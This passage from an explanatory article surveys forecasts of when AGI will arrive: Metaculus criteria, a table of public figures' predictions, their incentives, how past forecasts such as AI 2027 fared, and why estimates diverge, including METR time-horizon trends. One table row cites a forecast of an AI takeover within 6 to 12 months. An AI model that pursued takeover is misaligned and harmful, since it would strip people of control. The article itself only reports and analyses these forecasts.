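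The first question requires that the system's training data include no more than a handful of SAT exams, and a model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more. If this condition is applied strictly, the question could stay open long after models have solved far harder mathematics. A Metaculus median is therefore a forecast about a particular set of tests and how the site's staff will apply them, and it may differ by years from the date a reader has in mind.

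### Predictions by well-known people

People who seem to disagree about when AGI will arrive are often predicting different things. In the table below, the statements by Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang and Gary Marcus come from R&D World. Zvi reported the one by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Amodei's is from his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

| Person | Date of statement | Prediction | What they were predicting |
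|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2024 | Possibly as early as 2026 | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | March 2025 | In five to ten years | A system with all the complex abilities that people have |
| Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI co-founder | October 2025 | In about a decade | Agents that can work like an employee |
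| Gary Marcus, psychologist | October 2025 | Not close, with no date given | Flexible competence that carries over to new situations |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Spring 2026 | Already here | An agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Spring 2026 | Within a couple of years | An AI that can do almost any intellectual task on a computer, though unevenly |
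| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | September 2026 | Not through language models, with no date given | Human-level intelligence, including an understanding of the physical world |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Possibly within 6 to 12 months | A takeover by AI systems |

Huang's definition is by far the easiest to meet. He said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build a company like Nvidia, so he and Marcus may disagree more about definitions than about what AI can do.

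Brockman said in spring that OpenAI was "70 to 80% there" on AGI. By September he thought people would look back and date AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to GPT-6 Astra, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI's charter sets a harder, economic test. The company's launch materials made no formal claim to AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. They reported scores for Astra of 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests whether it can automate a workflow.

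Many of these people have a financial or reputational reason to lean one way. Brockman, Amodei and Huang help run companies that become more valuable when investors expect powerful AI soon, and Anthropic went public in November 2026. LeCun's company is building an alternative to language models. Marcus has criticised neural networks for decades and would lose some credibility if they led to AGI. Christiano and the AI Futures group want a pause, which is easier to argue for if the danger is close. But Christiano would look foolish within a year if nothing came of his warning, a risk Marcus doesn't face because he can't be held to a date.

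The AI Futures revision rested mainly on METR's work at Anthropic and came ten days before Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, so the November proofs don't explain the newest forecasts. Zvi's *AI #196* relays an astonished reaction to the proofs, rather than a revised forecast, from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have made errors in both directions. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. The scenario correctly emphasised coding in early 2026, but China did not merge its leading AI projects by the middle of the year as predicted, and AI companies were less secure against intruders than the scenario described.

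Lifland's dates show how unstable such forecasts can be. An earlier version of the model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he preferred 2030 because he thought the model had probably missed something. In August he said 2030 looked more accurate. Three months later, his median for a full AI researcher, a harder milestone, was 2027.

According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's staff hadn't expected much acceleration either. If METR's estimate is right, both underestimated the speedup, which was well above Greenblatt's range.

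Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* made a bolder prediction about software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The paper predicted that by the end of 2026, AIs would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on these tasks, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. METR's figure of a week doesn't refute this, because METR's tasks are more varied. Claude's millions of lines of Lean suggest that the prediction was reasonable for at least some work of this kind, since people would have needed many years to write them.

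### Why the dates differ

Some of the disagreement would disappear if everyone used the same definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 for a system that beats most professionals in every non-physical occupation, while the AI Futures group expects a system in 2027 that excels at AI research. Both could be right if the 2027 system were still a poor editor or social worker. The AI Futures group doubts that such a gap would last long, because the AI research system could quickly build the more general one.

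Forecasters who agree on the definition must still decide which past trend to extrapolate. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, notes that horizons had recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Over two more years, a one-week horizon would grow to two working years at the faster rate and nine weeks at the slower one.

The essay predicted that the slower rate would return in 2026 or 2027 because of limits on supply. Developers could increase reinforcement learning quickly because it used a small share of their computing power. A company that raises that share from 1% to 50% gets 50 times as much reinforcement learning from the same total budget, but it can do this only once before it has to buy more chips or find better methods. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months equals tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown hasn't happened yet. Lifland also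 thinks a shortage of good training data could delay progress more than his group's model allows for.

The strength of feedback matters most for forecasts of what happens after AI can do most research. Even Kokotajlo and Lifland, who use the same model, have disagreed about this and about how soon coding will be automated. In an earlier post from the AI Futures Project, Lifland attributed much of their disagreement over coding to a "pure vibes-level difference". Forecasters who share a detailed model still have to rely on judgement, but they can use the model to see where their judgements differ.

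The last part of the disagreement is whether skill transfers to new problems. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* argued in 2024 that the answer should affect anyone's estimate of when AGI will arrive. If language models couldn't reason in unfamiliar situations, and neither more training nor better tools would fix this, AGI was at least one breakthrough away. If they could, it was much more plausible that further scaling would produce an AI able to replace a human researcher, and progress might then become very fast.

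The essay's author gave probabilities, which makes it possible to check them:

- He gave a 75% chance that language models would keep improving at block puzzles and the ARC grids as they grew, and they did.
- He gave only a 10% chance that language models alone would reach 85% on the original ARC test before systems that combined them with other tools. He later noted that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed 85%, though whether it counts as a model working alone is debatable.
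- He gave a 65% chance that the current approach, with tools, would eventually do original AI research. Agents can now do much of the engineering, but Kirgis and colleagues' experiments and METR's open-ended tasks both found their judgement lacking.

He was therefore right to take general reasoning seriously and, if anything, too cautious about the puzzles. The third forecast, which has no deadline, matters most for the date of AGI.

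Few forecasters now doubt that models can solve some new problems, but they disagree about how well skill gained on problems with checkable answers will carry over to work without such answers. Someone who expects it to carry over fully can extend METR's trend and predict that models will complete month-long projects by spring 2027, while someone who expects it to carry over poorly can point to evidence from the same year, showing how little OpenAI's agents can do at 80% reliability, and predict a much later date.
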